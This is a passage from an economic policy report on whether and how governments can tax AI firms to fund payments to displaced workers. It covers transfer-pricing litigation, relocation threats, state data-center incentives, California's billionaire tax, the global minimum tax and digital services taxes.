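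Ireland and Apple both appealed. The Irish government said that it had applied its ordinary law, that the profits came largely from work done in the United States, and that the Commission was interfering in national taxation. It also had a commercial reason to appeal. Ireland attracts multinationals partly by offering low and predictable tax, and ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax. A €13 billion bill for past years might have driven away companies worth more to Ireland than the money it collected. Irish critics thought the government should have taken the money.

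A lower EU court annulled the order in 2020. In September 2024 the EU Court of Justice reversed that judgment and upheld the Commission's order in full. It agreed that the profits belonged to the Irish branches, since the head offices had done nothing to earn them.

The American government bore part of the cost of Ireland's windfall, because US law lets companies deduct some foreign tax from their American tax. Apple recorded a US credit of $4.8 billion for its Irish bill. Even when a court rules that a technology company paid too little tax, the money may not go to the country that wants to fund a dole.

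In 2017 the European Commission decided that Luxembourg had let Amazon avoid about €250 million of tax by approving an inflated license fee. The fee moved profit from Amazon's European sales company to a partnership that Luxembourg did not tax. The Court of Justice rejected the claim in December 2023 because the Commission had judged the fee by international guidelines that Luxembourg had not written into its own law.

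The IRS had also challenged this structure. It argued that the Luxembourg partnership had paid Amazon's American parent too little for the technology, while the Commission argued that the sales company had paid the partnership too much. Amazon largely defeated both claims, so the disputed profit stayed in the partnership, out of reach of both authorities.

### Time, success and delay

The table counts the years from the first disputed tax year to the latest ruling or, where there has been none, to 2026:

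| Case | First disputed year | Stage reached | Years | Share of the claim upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, original price | 2010 | Tax Court opinion, 2025 | 15 | 11% to 14% of the increase in value |
| Meta, later adjustments | 2017 | Tax Court | 9 so far | Undecided |
| Microsoft | 2004 | IRS appeals office | 22 so far | Undecided |
| Apple and Ireland | 2003 | Final judgment, 2024 | 21 | All |
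| Amazon and Luxembourg | 2006 | Final judgment, 2023 | 17 | None |

These are famous disputes over very large sums, so they are a poor guide to ordinary audits. The IRS also wins sometimes. In 2020 the Tax Court largely sided with it against Coca-Cola, where the agency could compare the company's foreign affiliates with its independent bottlers. An AI developer's subsidiary has no obvious equivalent of an independent bottler. Even with that comparison available, the Coca-Cola case did not reach an appeals court until June 2026, about a decade after the dispute began, according to *Coca-Cola's $20B tax fight reaches federal appeals court this week* (Randall, 2026).

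An American company can contest a tax bill before paying it. It normally has 90 days after a formal notice to petition the Tax Court, and the IRS generally cannot collect until the court has decided. The company owes interest for that period. By June 2026, Microsoft had set aside $9.4 billion for interest on all its disputed tax.

A company still gains by delaying payment if it earns more on the money than the IRS charges in interest. If it withholds $10 billion for ten years at 7% interest and then loses in court, it owes $19.7 billion. If it earned 12% a year on the money, it has $31.1 billion and keeps $11.4 billion after paying the bill, before tax on those earnings. A government that borrowed the missing $10 billion at 4% would owe $14.8 billion, less than the $19.7 billion it would collect. But the government would lose money if it lost the case or settled for a fraction of the claim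 after a decade of paying people from borrowed money.

In Europe, by contrast, Apple had to pay about €14.3 billion, including interest, into an escrow account in 2018, six years before the final judgment. A similar rule in the United States would remove much of what companies gain by delaying payment. But it would also let the IRS tie up a company's money based on a bad estimate, and in Meta's first case the court rejected most of the IRS's estimate.

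### What the IRS can audit

Cases like these need lawyers, economists and engineers for years. The Facebook case began with a demand for $1.73 million, and the opinion lists 17 lawyers for the IRS and 23 for the company.

Kiel writes that budget cuts during the 2010s led to a steep fall in corporate audits. Congress tried to reverse this in 2022 with about $80 billion in extra IRS funding over ten years. In 2024 the IRS planned to audit 22.6% of companies with assets above $250 million for tax year 2026, up from 8.8% for 2019.

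Congress has since taken back more than half of the $80 billion. The IRS workforce fell from about 103,000 in January 2025 to about 77,000 in May, and the agency lost roughly a quarter of its revenue agents, the staff who examine complicated returns. New employees cannot quickly replace people who know how to value software rights. The audit target for 2026 predates these losses, so it is a poor guide to what the agency can do now.

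A weaker IRS also affects companies it never takes to court. A company is more likely to set an aggressive price for a license if it expects no audit, or expects an overstretched agency to settle cheaply.

### Paying a monthly dole from disputed tax

A dole of $1,000 a month for 30 million adults without work would cost $30 billion a month. The $15.89 billion that the IRS wants from Meta for three years of tax would cover about 16 days. The $28.9 billion it wants from Microsoft would cover about 29 days, and the earliest profits in that dispute were earned more than two decades ago.

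A government would be unwise to rely on lawsuits to fund a dole, and it would not need to, because companies pay most corporate tax without dispute. In the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, the federal government collected roughly $270 billion in corporate income tax, even after the large deductions for AI investment. The claims against Meta and Microsoft average about $5.3 billion and $2.9 billion for each year they cover, and any money the government won in court would be extra.

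That addresses concerns about timing better than concerns about the amount, because companies calculate the undisputed tax using their own transfer prices. In the earlier example, a developer that charges its subsidiary $1 billion pays the United States $210 million on time. Suppose the IRS says the right fee is $7 billion and wins 11% of the difference, its low result against Meta. It then collects about $140 million more, perhaps fifteen years later. The remaining $1.1 billion was never due if the court is right, but if it ruled wrongly because nobody could prove what the model was worth, the government has lost most of the revenue even though no company refused to pay.

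Disputes would also matter more if the tax fell only on AI firms. Today's corporate tax comes from so many companies that one dispute barely affects the total. If five AI firms each supplied a fifth of the money for the $360 billion dole, and one of them contested 30% of its bill, the government would be short $21.6 billion a year until the case ended. It could cover the gap by borrowing, or it could pay the dole out of general taxation so that recipients' checks did not depend on any one firm.

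A court victory produces a single large payment, which suits one-time spending better than a continuing dole. Ireland has said it will spend the Apple money on infrastructure. If the United States won all $15.89 billion from Meta and invested it at a return of 4%, the income would pay $1,000 a month to about 53,000 people.

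## Whether AI firms can threaten to leave or stop investing

In most of these court disputes, companies moved profit between subsidiaries while their staff and equipment stayed where they were. A company can also threaten to move the business itself or build its next project somewhere else unless the government lowers its tax. How seriously a government should take the threat depends on what the company could earn elsewhere and what the move would cost.

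### When leaving pays

A firm that cares only about profit after tax stays as long as:

home profit − home tax ≥ foreign profit − foreign tax − moving cost

These are yearly amounts, so the firm spreads the one-time cost of moving over the years in which it expects to benefit. Rearranging gives the most tax the home country can charge without losing the firm:

highest home tax = foreign tax + moving cost + (home profit − foreign profit)

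Suppose an AI firm makes a profit of $10 billion a year in the United States, and could make $9.5 billion in a country that taxes profit at 15%. It would owe about $1.4 billion a year in tax there.

| | Moving costs $3 billion a year | Moving costs $0.1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit left after moving | $5.1 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Highest home tax | $4.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Highest home tax rate | 49% | 20% |
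| Response to a 21% rate | Stays | Leaves |
| Response to a 33% rate | Stays | Leaves |

If moving is too expensive for a firm to leave, a government that cuts its tax rate to keep the firm gives up revenue unnecessarily. But if the firm would stay at 20% and leave at 21%, the government collects more by charging 20%. Only the firm knows its moving costs, and it has an incentive to understate them, so it can win a tax cut by threatening to leave even when it would have stayed.

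A government can also lose more revenue by giving in to a firm's threat than by letting the firm leave, because other firms will want the same tax cut. Ten firms that each earn $10 billion pay $21 billion in total at a 21% tax rate. If one leaves, the other nine still pay $18.9 billion. If the government keeps all ten by cutting the rate to 15%, it collects only $15 billion.

A firm makes the same comparison for each new project, when it has nothing to move yet, so even an AI firm that could never afford to relocate can refuse to expand.

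### How the bargain changes after construction

A company that can choose among several countries gets good terms from the one it picks. Once it has built a mine or a plant there, it cannot easily take its investment away, and the government can raise its taxes or even seize the property. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the plant as a hostage.

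For example, a data center might cost $10 billion to build and bring in $2.5 billion a year above its running costs for six years. Before construction, the company will accept only a tax that lets it recover its $10 billion with a normal return. Once the data center is built, the company does better to run it than to close it, as long as it keeps any of the $2.5 billion. If the state took $2 billion a year, the company would lose $7 billion on the project, but if it closed the data center on the first day, it would lose nearly all of the $10 billion, recovering only what it could get for the chips.

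A company that expects a government to raise its taxes after it builds data centers won't build them, or will demand a contract that fixes its taxes in advance. A government that keeps its power to raise taxes later may therefore have fewer data centers to tax.

Vernon's theory fits mines and oil wells better than factories. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in tendency for power to pass to the government. Manufacturers have know-how that is hard to copy, and they can keep the government interested by offering new investments. Eden and colleagues cite research finding that the Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they wanted to enter the market, and that this power shrank as local suppliers and dealers came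 to depend on the carmakers.

Even oil companies have won such contests. They defeated Canada's National Energy Program by getting help from the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and canceling new investments.

Vernon wrote mainly about foreign companies, but he later saw similar bargaining in companies' home countries. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, reports that Vernon expected European and Japanese firms to threaten to leave home "unless more privileges are forthcoming."

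A data center resembles a mine because its owner cannot move it. But the chips inside go out of date, so an AI firm has to keep reinvesting, as a manufacturer does. If it stops, the government's leverage from having the data center in its territory shrinks quickly. If chips last five years, an owner who stops replacing them will have withdrawn most of its capital within five years.

### How taxes affect investment

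Marxist and free-market theorists have both argued that any government in a capitalist economy must protect the owners of capital, because the owners can stop investing. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine this claim and concluded that it is false for policies already in force. With the right taxes and transfers, a government can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without stopping private investment. A profit tax with expensing can work like this, because it leaves the normal return untaxed.

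Przeworski and Wallerstein found that the danger to investment comes when owners expect a policy that is not yet in force. Suppose Congress announces that the tax rate will rise from 21% to 33% next year. As in the earlier example, a company that buys $100 of servers now deducts the cost at 21%, so it puts in $79 and gets back only $72.36. If it waits until the new rate applies, it deducts the cost at 33%, puts in $67, and gets back the same $72.36, an 8% return. The company therefore waits, even though the tax would not deter it once in force.

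A government that debates an AI tax for three years could lose investment before it collects any revenue. It could avoid much of the loss by letting companies that invest in the meantime deduct their costs at the new rate.

Governments seem to respond to weak investment. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with lower corporate taxes, especially during economic crises, but the effect was relatively small.

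The best recent evidence on how companies respond to tax changes comes from the 2017 US tax law, which cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% and expanded expensing. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) estimates that the law raised corporate investment by about 11% and initially reduced corporate tax revenue by about 40%. It also finds that expensing produces more investment per dollar of lost revenue than a lower rate does.

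If a tax increase has a similar effect in reverse, raising the rate to 33% would reduce investment by roughly a tenth. Even if taxable profit eventually fell by a tenth too, the state would collect about 40% more than it does at 21%. If firms did not respond to the increase, it would collect 57% more. The loss is substantial, but much smaller than it would be if firms stopped investing.

These estimates cover ordinary companies, and AI firms could respond more or less strongly to a tax increase. A chipmaker with large economic rents has more reason to keep investing, while a developer that can serve the same customers from another country has a weaker incentive to keep its profits at home.

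### Which parts of an AI firm can move

An AI firm consists of several parts, and some would be much harder to move than others:

| Part | How it could move | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | The owner builds the next one abroad | Existing buildings and power connections stay behind |
| Chips | The owner ships them abroad or sends new ones there | The US government controls exports, and new chips are scarce |
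| Staff | Employees emigrate or join foreign companies | Thousands of people would need visas and a reason to go |
| Model weights | The firm copies them to a foreign data center | They are useless without chips, and the government could forbid the transfer |
| Legal headquarters | A new foreign company takes over the American one | US tax law often ignores the change |

A firm can easily move its legal headquarters on paper, but that may not reduce its tax. If the American company's former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, US law generally still taxes the parent as an American company, unless the group already does substantial business in the new country.

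The government could also stop the firm from leaving. Anders Woodruff argues this in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A frontier company is one that develops the most capable models. Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape US control completely and would therefore have to take its chips, money, staff and technology with it.

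He argues that the president could block a relocation without Congress. The Export Administration Regulations already cover advanced AI chips, and shipping chips abroad counts as an export even without a sale. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such transactions, and violating either law can lead to prison.

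A secret move would be close to impossible. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Its cloud providers, banks and shipping companies would face penalties for helping.

The company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Woodruff expects it would fall behind its rivals. The US government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they kept supplying the firm. The company could also lose access to every bank that wants to do business in the United States.

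Woodruff compares Washington's likely reaction to an AI company leaving with how it would react if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. He thinks blocking a departure would be much easier, legally and politically, than nationalizing the company. He concludes that AI companies cannot bargain by threatening to relocate.

Woodruff argues convincingly that the government could stop an AI company from leaving suddenly, at least if the president wanted to. The president might not want to, especially if the company had good relations with the White House and was leaving over a tax the president also opposed. The government already lets companies sell advanced chips abroad and build data centers in the Gulf states. Woodruff replies that American firms profit from those sales, whereas a company that leaves takes its profits with it.

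The legal argument also has weak points. Emergency powers require a threat from abroad, and it is doubtful that a company moving to Canada to pay less tax counts as one. Courts have ruled that the emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs, though Woodruff argues that a ban on transactions is different from a tax. Existing export rules also apply less clearly to model weights than to chips.

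Gradual moves are harder to stop because no single step would look like a departure. A company could keep its American data centers, build most of its new ones abroad, and hire more of its researchers in London or Toronto. Woodruff expects the government to object to this as well, and notes that the Biden administration issued a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The government later withdrew the rule.

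The larger limitation of export controls, for funding a dole, is that a company can pay less US tax without escaping US control. It can license its models cheaply to a foreign subsidiary while its chips and staff stay in the US. Export controls can also keep existing chips in the country, but they can't make companies buy more. And if investors think the government may trap their money, some will fund new AI companies abroad from the start, as Vernon's theory predicts.

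### Competition between American states

A threat to build elsewhere is more believable within the United States, because a company can choose among fifty states with no export controls between them. Many states exempt data centers from sales tax. Without an exemption, a company that buys $10 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax would owe $600 million. If two states want the data center and each fears the other will offer an exemption, both may offer one. The company then builds where it would have built anyway and keeps the $600 million.

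The state tax break leaves the company with $600 million less state tax to deduct from its federal taxable profit, so at 21% it owes the federal government up to $126 million more. A national dole could therefore gain slightly from the tax break, though the state loses much more.

Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, lost $1.6 billion in sales and use tax to them in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Boondoggle's *The Cult of Data Centers* cites this figure from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* says many states also exempt data centers' electricity purchases from tax, and it urges local governments to tax that electricity.

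The exemptions do not show how much investment would disappear without them. One person interviewed for *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, said that incentives "are necessary for data centers" but warned officials against offering too much. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, says companies often choose sites in secret, which makes states and towns compete with one another and weakens their bargaining position. Officials who do not know what other places have offered may offer larger incentives than needed.

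When companies do respond to a state's taxes, much of the activity stays in the country. Giroud and Rauh (2019), in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, found that about half of the effect of state taxes on companies operating in several states came from shifting activity to other states. A tax charged in every state would give companies no reason for that kind of move, which is an argument for funding a dole nationally.

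A dispute in Seattle shows how much a company can gain by holding back one project. In May 2018 the city council voted to charge large employers $275 a year for each employee. The tax was meant to raise about $47 million a year for housing and services for homeless people. Before the vote, Amazon had paused planning for a new office tower. It had about 45,000 employees in the city, so it would have owed about $12 million a year. Moving its headquarters would have cost far more than that, but putting a new tower elsewhere would have cost much less than moving. Amazon and other businesses then funded a campaign for a referendum on the tax, and the council repealed it in June, less than a month after passing it.

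In 2020, however, the council passed a much larger tax on the payrolls of big employers, which has raised more than $200 million a year. Amazon kept its headquarters in Seattle but directed much of its later growth to nearby Bellevue.

Many places now do not want the investment that AI firms might withhold. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

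State governments have also become more demanding. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took AI data centers off the state's fast track for permits, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. He also required local approval and enforceable commitments on power and water, and barred state agencies from signing agreements that could hide the terms of a project.

A company gains no leverage by threatening not to build a data center in a town that has just voted against one. It may have to pay more in the places that still accept them. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects local decisions to limit construction more than federal policy does, and projects a 38-gigawatt power shortfall for data centers between 2026 and 2028. When sites with power are this scarce, a state that has one can charge more tax before the company looks elsewhere. But fewer data centers could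 also mean less AI output for the federal government to tax.

### California's tax on billionaires

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires rather than firms, which had already led some of them to leave the state. Billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026 would have owed a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, generally excluding real estate and pensions. Health care would have received 90% of the revenue.

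California has around 250 billionaires with more than $2 trillion between them, according to the California Budget & Policy Center. Five percent of $2 trillion is $100 billion, which is what the health care workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise. In the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40*, the state's Legislative Analyst expected it to raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years, but thought the state might lose up to $1 billion a year in income tax if billionaires left or found other ways to reduce their tax.

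Economists disagreed about whether California would gain from its proposed billionaire tax. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) describes two estimates. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research center, estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30% of the taxable wealth had already left the state. After subtracting the future income tax lost from departing billionaires, it estimated a net loss of $38.9 billion. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper, co-written by one of the tax's drafters, estimated revenue of about $100 billion. It found that California's billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax.

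The Hoover result implies that the lost income tax would be worth about $69 billion today. If the $3.2 billion figure is right, that is more than 21 years of all the tax billionaires pay. The two papers therefore differ on how much tax billionaires pay now and how many would leave. CalTax, a taxpayers' lobby group, cites an even larger loss of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year.

The residency date was meant to make leaving pointless, since anyone who moved after January 1 would still owe the tax. But the proposal was public before then, and the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began cutting their ties with California in time. Przeworski and Wallerstein predicted this kind of response to a tax that people expect but do not yet have to pay. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to stay for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances, in a deal under which Meta would give him non-voting shares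 that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

When a founder leaves, the state loses his personal income tax, but his company's data centers, engineers and profits do not move with him. California's experience is therefore better evidence about taxing the personal wealth of AI founders than about taxing their companies.

Wealthy opponents also gave $378.4 million to defeat the measure and support rival measures, while its supporters raised $33.5 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Brin alone gave about $102 million. Spending that much can make financial sense for someone in his position. A person with $200 billion of taxable wealth would owe $10 billion, so spending $100 million pays off if it raises the chance of defeat by more than one percentage point.

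Voters rejected Proposition 40, with 52.9% against it in the November 9 count. The spending may have changed the result, but it was not the only influence. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax because he expected wealthy residents to leave, and he called for a national tax on billionaires instead. The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026).

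They also passed Proposition 42, one of the rival measures. It led by 2.6 percentage points with an estimated 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The measure bans new state taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, write that it also blocks a differently written tax on assets. For example, California could not adopt a state version of Altman's yearly tax on company shares unless voters amended the constitution again, though Congress could still adopt a federal one.

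The failed tax proposal left California with less power to tax wealth than it had before. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it now has to overturn the ban as well.

### Whether countries should tax capital together

If capital escapes a tax by moving, governments could agree to tax it everywhere. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, consider a future in which machines can do all work and almost all income goes to owners of capital. They argue that a tax on capital that rises with wealth would then be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing without limit, and that countries would have to coordinate it.

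One argument is that automation would make capital more mobile for three reasons. First, owners would reinvest faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take one year. Second, automated factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers. Third, some could operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

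Trammell and Patel admit that coordination would become harder too. Tax havens have small economies today, so other countries can punish them at little cost. In an automated world, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others and be too powerful to punish.

Brian Albrecht, also an economist, replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a worldwide tax would stop investors from moving capital abroad but would not stop people from saving less. If savers insist on a return of 4% after tax, a 33% tax means an investment must earn about 6% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn 5%. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and their wages fall. In the long run, workers bear the tax because savers still get their 4%.

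In that case, a dole funded by a tax on capital would mostly move money from workers to people without jobs. Albrecht adds that the conditions Trammell and Patel describe would make this worse, because a tax reduces investment more when machines easily replace workers and savers respond strongly to returns.

The two sides are partly talking about different times. Albrecht writes about the decades when people still earn wages, which is when a government would first need a dole. He doubts that wages will ever shrink to nothing, because investors must keep replacing outdated equipment and returns may eventually be too low to justify building more. Trammell and Patel consider what happens if wages do become negligible. Workers would then have little in wages to lose from a tax on capital, though Trammell and Patel concede that such a tax would slow growth more than it does today.

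Albrecht's objection is strongest against a tax on the normal return to investment, which a profit tax does not tax if firms can deduct the full cost of investments immediately. Trammell and Patel themselves note that a flat consumption tax would not discourage saving, although they doubt it would prevent wealth from becoming concentrated.

Expensing does not solve the problem of mobile rent, however. Suppose a developer can earn $10 billion of rent a year from its models in either of two countries, one with a 21% tax rate and the other with a 15% rate. Neither tax would stop the developer from investing, but it would save $600 million a year by earning the rent in the country with the lower rate. If the countries agreed on a common rate, they would remove that incentive without taxing the normal return.

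## Whether other countries can tax American AI firms

Most countries have no large AI developer of their own. When AI replaces workers in these countries, their governments lose the tax on those workers' wages, while the developer reports its profit in the United States or a low-tax country.

Suppose a British company replaces an employee on £40,000 a year with a service from an American developer. The employee and the company together used to pay about £12,900 in income tax and national insurance, Britain's payroll tax. The company saves £45,250 in salary and national insurance and deducts the developer's fee from its taxable profit. Britain's loss depends on the size of that fee:

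| Developer's yearly fee | Rise in the British company's profit | Tax on that profit at 25% | Tax that Britain loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | £30,250 | £7,600 | £5,400 |
| £40,000 | £5,250 | £1,300 | £11,600 |

If an American company deducted the fees it paid to an American AI developer, the US government could still tax the developer's profit from those fees. Britain cannot do this when the customer is British. It therefore benefits when developers compete and fees fall, because British companies keep more of the saving, even though the same competition reduces the profit that the United States could tax.

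### A simulation of a country that imports AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models this situation with 2,000 simulated households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over cognitive work. A foreign owner supplies the AI and charges a license fee equal to a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy. In the long run, the fee is about 13% of the country's annual output.

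Local firms deduct the fee, and competition drives the profit on robots and servers down to almost nothing, so the ordinary corporate tax has very little to collect. Wossnig then tries other taxes. One is a levy on AI revenue earned in the country. Another is a withholding tax, which takes a share of each license fee before it goes abroad:

| Policy | Revenue as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
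|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on license fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

A tax on income from local servers raises almost nothing in the long run, because anyone can buy similar servers and competition removes the profit from owning them. It would raise more during the transition, while servers are still scarce. The levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of output whether the servers are in the country or abroad.

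None of these taxes would raise nearly enough to pay for a dole that costs 9.8% of GDP, which is what $1,000 a month for every adult would cost in the United States. The 10% levy would pay for a little over a third of it. If a dole only for people without work cost 1.1% of GDP, the levy would raise more than three times that amount, but the government would also have to replace the wage taxes it had lost.

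The last column of the table shows a slower effect, in which the foreign owner spends its license fees on shares in the country's businesses until it owns most of them. If it instead takes all the fees home as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but the economy ends up a quarter or more smaller because less of the country's income is invested.

Wossnig calls the size of the license fee illustrative, along with the rates of the robot tax, the levy and the withholding tax. The most important of these is the fee, which represents the markup that AI developers might charge in a mature market. At present the leading developers lose money. Varying the markup between 10% and 40% changes the revenue but not the ranking of the taxes. His 30% withholding rate is higher than most tax treaties allow. At a treaty limit of 10%, the tax would raise about 1.3% of output.

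The results in the table assume that the AI owner does not respond to the tax. If the owner supplies less AI when it keeps less of the fee, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, while revenue as a share of output hardly changes. Losing about a fifth of output to raise revenue equal to a few percent of output would be a bad bargain. The size of that loss is also a guess, because no country has taxed AI this way.

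The owner can also use transfer pricing to book the fee in another country. In the simulation, this cuts revenue under a full set of taxes from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A government can write its levy so that moving servers doesn't change the tax owed, but it still needs auditors to find out where the money went.

### The global minimum tax

An international agreement already limits what a company can gain by booking profit in a low-tax country. The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, aims to make every corporate group with yearly revenue above €750 million pay at least 15% tax in each country where it reports a profit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs the negotiations.

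Suppose an American developer books $2 billion of profit in a low-tax country and pays 5% there, or $100 million. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, that is $200 million short of the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect the $200 million through a local minimum tax. If it does not, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, the other countries where the group has staff and equipment can divide it under the undertaxed profits rule.

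On January 5, 2026, the OECD announced that American groups would be exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The exemption covers financial years that begin in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Dozens of countries, including many former tax havens, still have local minimum taxes that apply to American subsidiaries. In the example, the low-tax country can therefore still collect the $200 million. If it does not, no other foreign government can use the minimum tax rules to collect it.

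The United States has its own minimum tax of 12.6% to 14% on foreign profits, but it applies to a company's total across all foreign countries. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, which set a 15% minimum, it owes another $15 on its profit in the second country. If the American system used the same rate, the company would owe only $10 more, because the high tax in the first country partly offsets the lack of tax in the second.

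The US Treasury and business groups defend the deal by saying that American companies already face robust minimum taxes at home. Tax Justice UK, a campaign group, sees the deal as an attempt to hollow out a landmark agreement. Milin and Georges, who write for an American coalition against corporate tax avoidance, think the exemption weakens the minimum tax, but they prefer it to a collapse of the agreement or to the tax and trade penalties that American politicians had threatened. They also note that the same agreement made the rules more generous toward some tax incentives everywhere, including research credits.

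The Treasury's case is hard to reconcile with the 4.9% tax rate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla paid on their US profit for 2025. The global rules largely count postponed tax as paid, but including it raises their rate only to about 14%. The exemption depends on the United States keeping a corporate rate of at least 20% and a meaningful minimum tax, and the OECD will review the arrangement by 2029. If the United States weakened its minimum tax further, other countries would have grounds to reopen the arrangement.

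Even the original rules would have brought little money to a country like Britain. If a developer books its British fees in Ireland and pays 15% there, it owes no top-up tax, and Ireland keeps the revenue. Britain benefits indirectly, because a company that moves profit out of reach of Britain's 25% tax now saves 10 percentage points instead of as much as 25. The undertaxed profits rule could have given Britain a share of tax on profits in a haven, but that rule no longer applies to American groups.

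### Digital services taxes

Some countries tax large technology firms' revenue from local users instead of trying to find the profit. Firms owe this digital services tax whether or not they make a profit in the country. Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020 on search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies to groups with revenue above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users. The British government's *Digital services tax review report* describes the tax as an interim measure until countries agree on how to share the right to tax such firms.

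The UK's digital services tax raised £944 million in the 2025-26 financial year, 17% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). That is about £17 for each British adult. In November 2025, Bloomberg Tax reported an official forecast of £1.4 billion for 2030-31. France's 3% tax raised roughly €750 million in 2024.

The European Union may add a tax of its own. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of its national leaders, has proposed a 3% levy on revenue from digital advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to groups with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and €50 million from digital services in the EU.

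Estimates of what the EU digital levy would raise vary widely. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that opposes the levy, expects about €35 billion over seven years, or €5 billion a year, according to EconoTimes. An earlier Euronews report, *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026), gave a maximum five times as high. Raising €25 billion at a 3% rate would require €833 billion of taxable revenue, so the higher figure probably assumes a broader tax. The money would go into the EU budget, not to a dole.

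A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from firms with thin margins. At 3%, it takes 10% of the profit of a firm with a 30% margin and 60% of the profit of a firm with a 5% margin. Like a token tax, a tax on revenue would apply to AI developers before they become profitable, but firms may pass the cost on. After Britain introduced its tax, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown there and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%.

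None of these taxes was designed for AI. Britain's would probably miss most of the license fees in Wossnig's model, because an insurer that pays a developer for access to an AI model is not buying advertising, social media or a place in an online market. Britain could add AI services to the activities it taxes. The levy in the simulation goes much further. Its rate is five times Britain's, and it taxes everything AI adds to the country's output.

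### Retaliation by the United States

Nearly all the firms that pay these digital taxes are American, and the US government considers the taxes discriminatory. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated those of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It decided on 25% tariffs in response, then suspended them while countries negotiated at the OECD.

American pressure against digital taxes increased in 2025. Canada had passed a 3% tax on digital revenue earned since 2022, which its parliamentary budget office expected to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. On June 27, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada canceled it two days later, the day before the first payments were due. Canada sends about three quarters of its exported goods to the United States, so the trade it was protecting was worth far more than the C$1.4 billion a year it gave up.

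In April 2026 Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax, Lacey (2026) reports in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*. On June 26 he threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, overriding existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States only a day earlier, Stan (2026) notes in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*.

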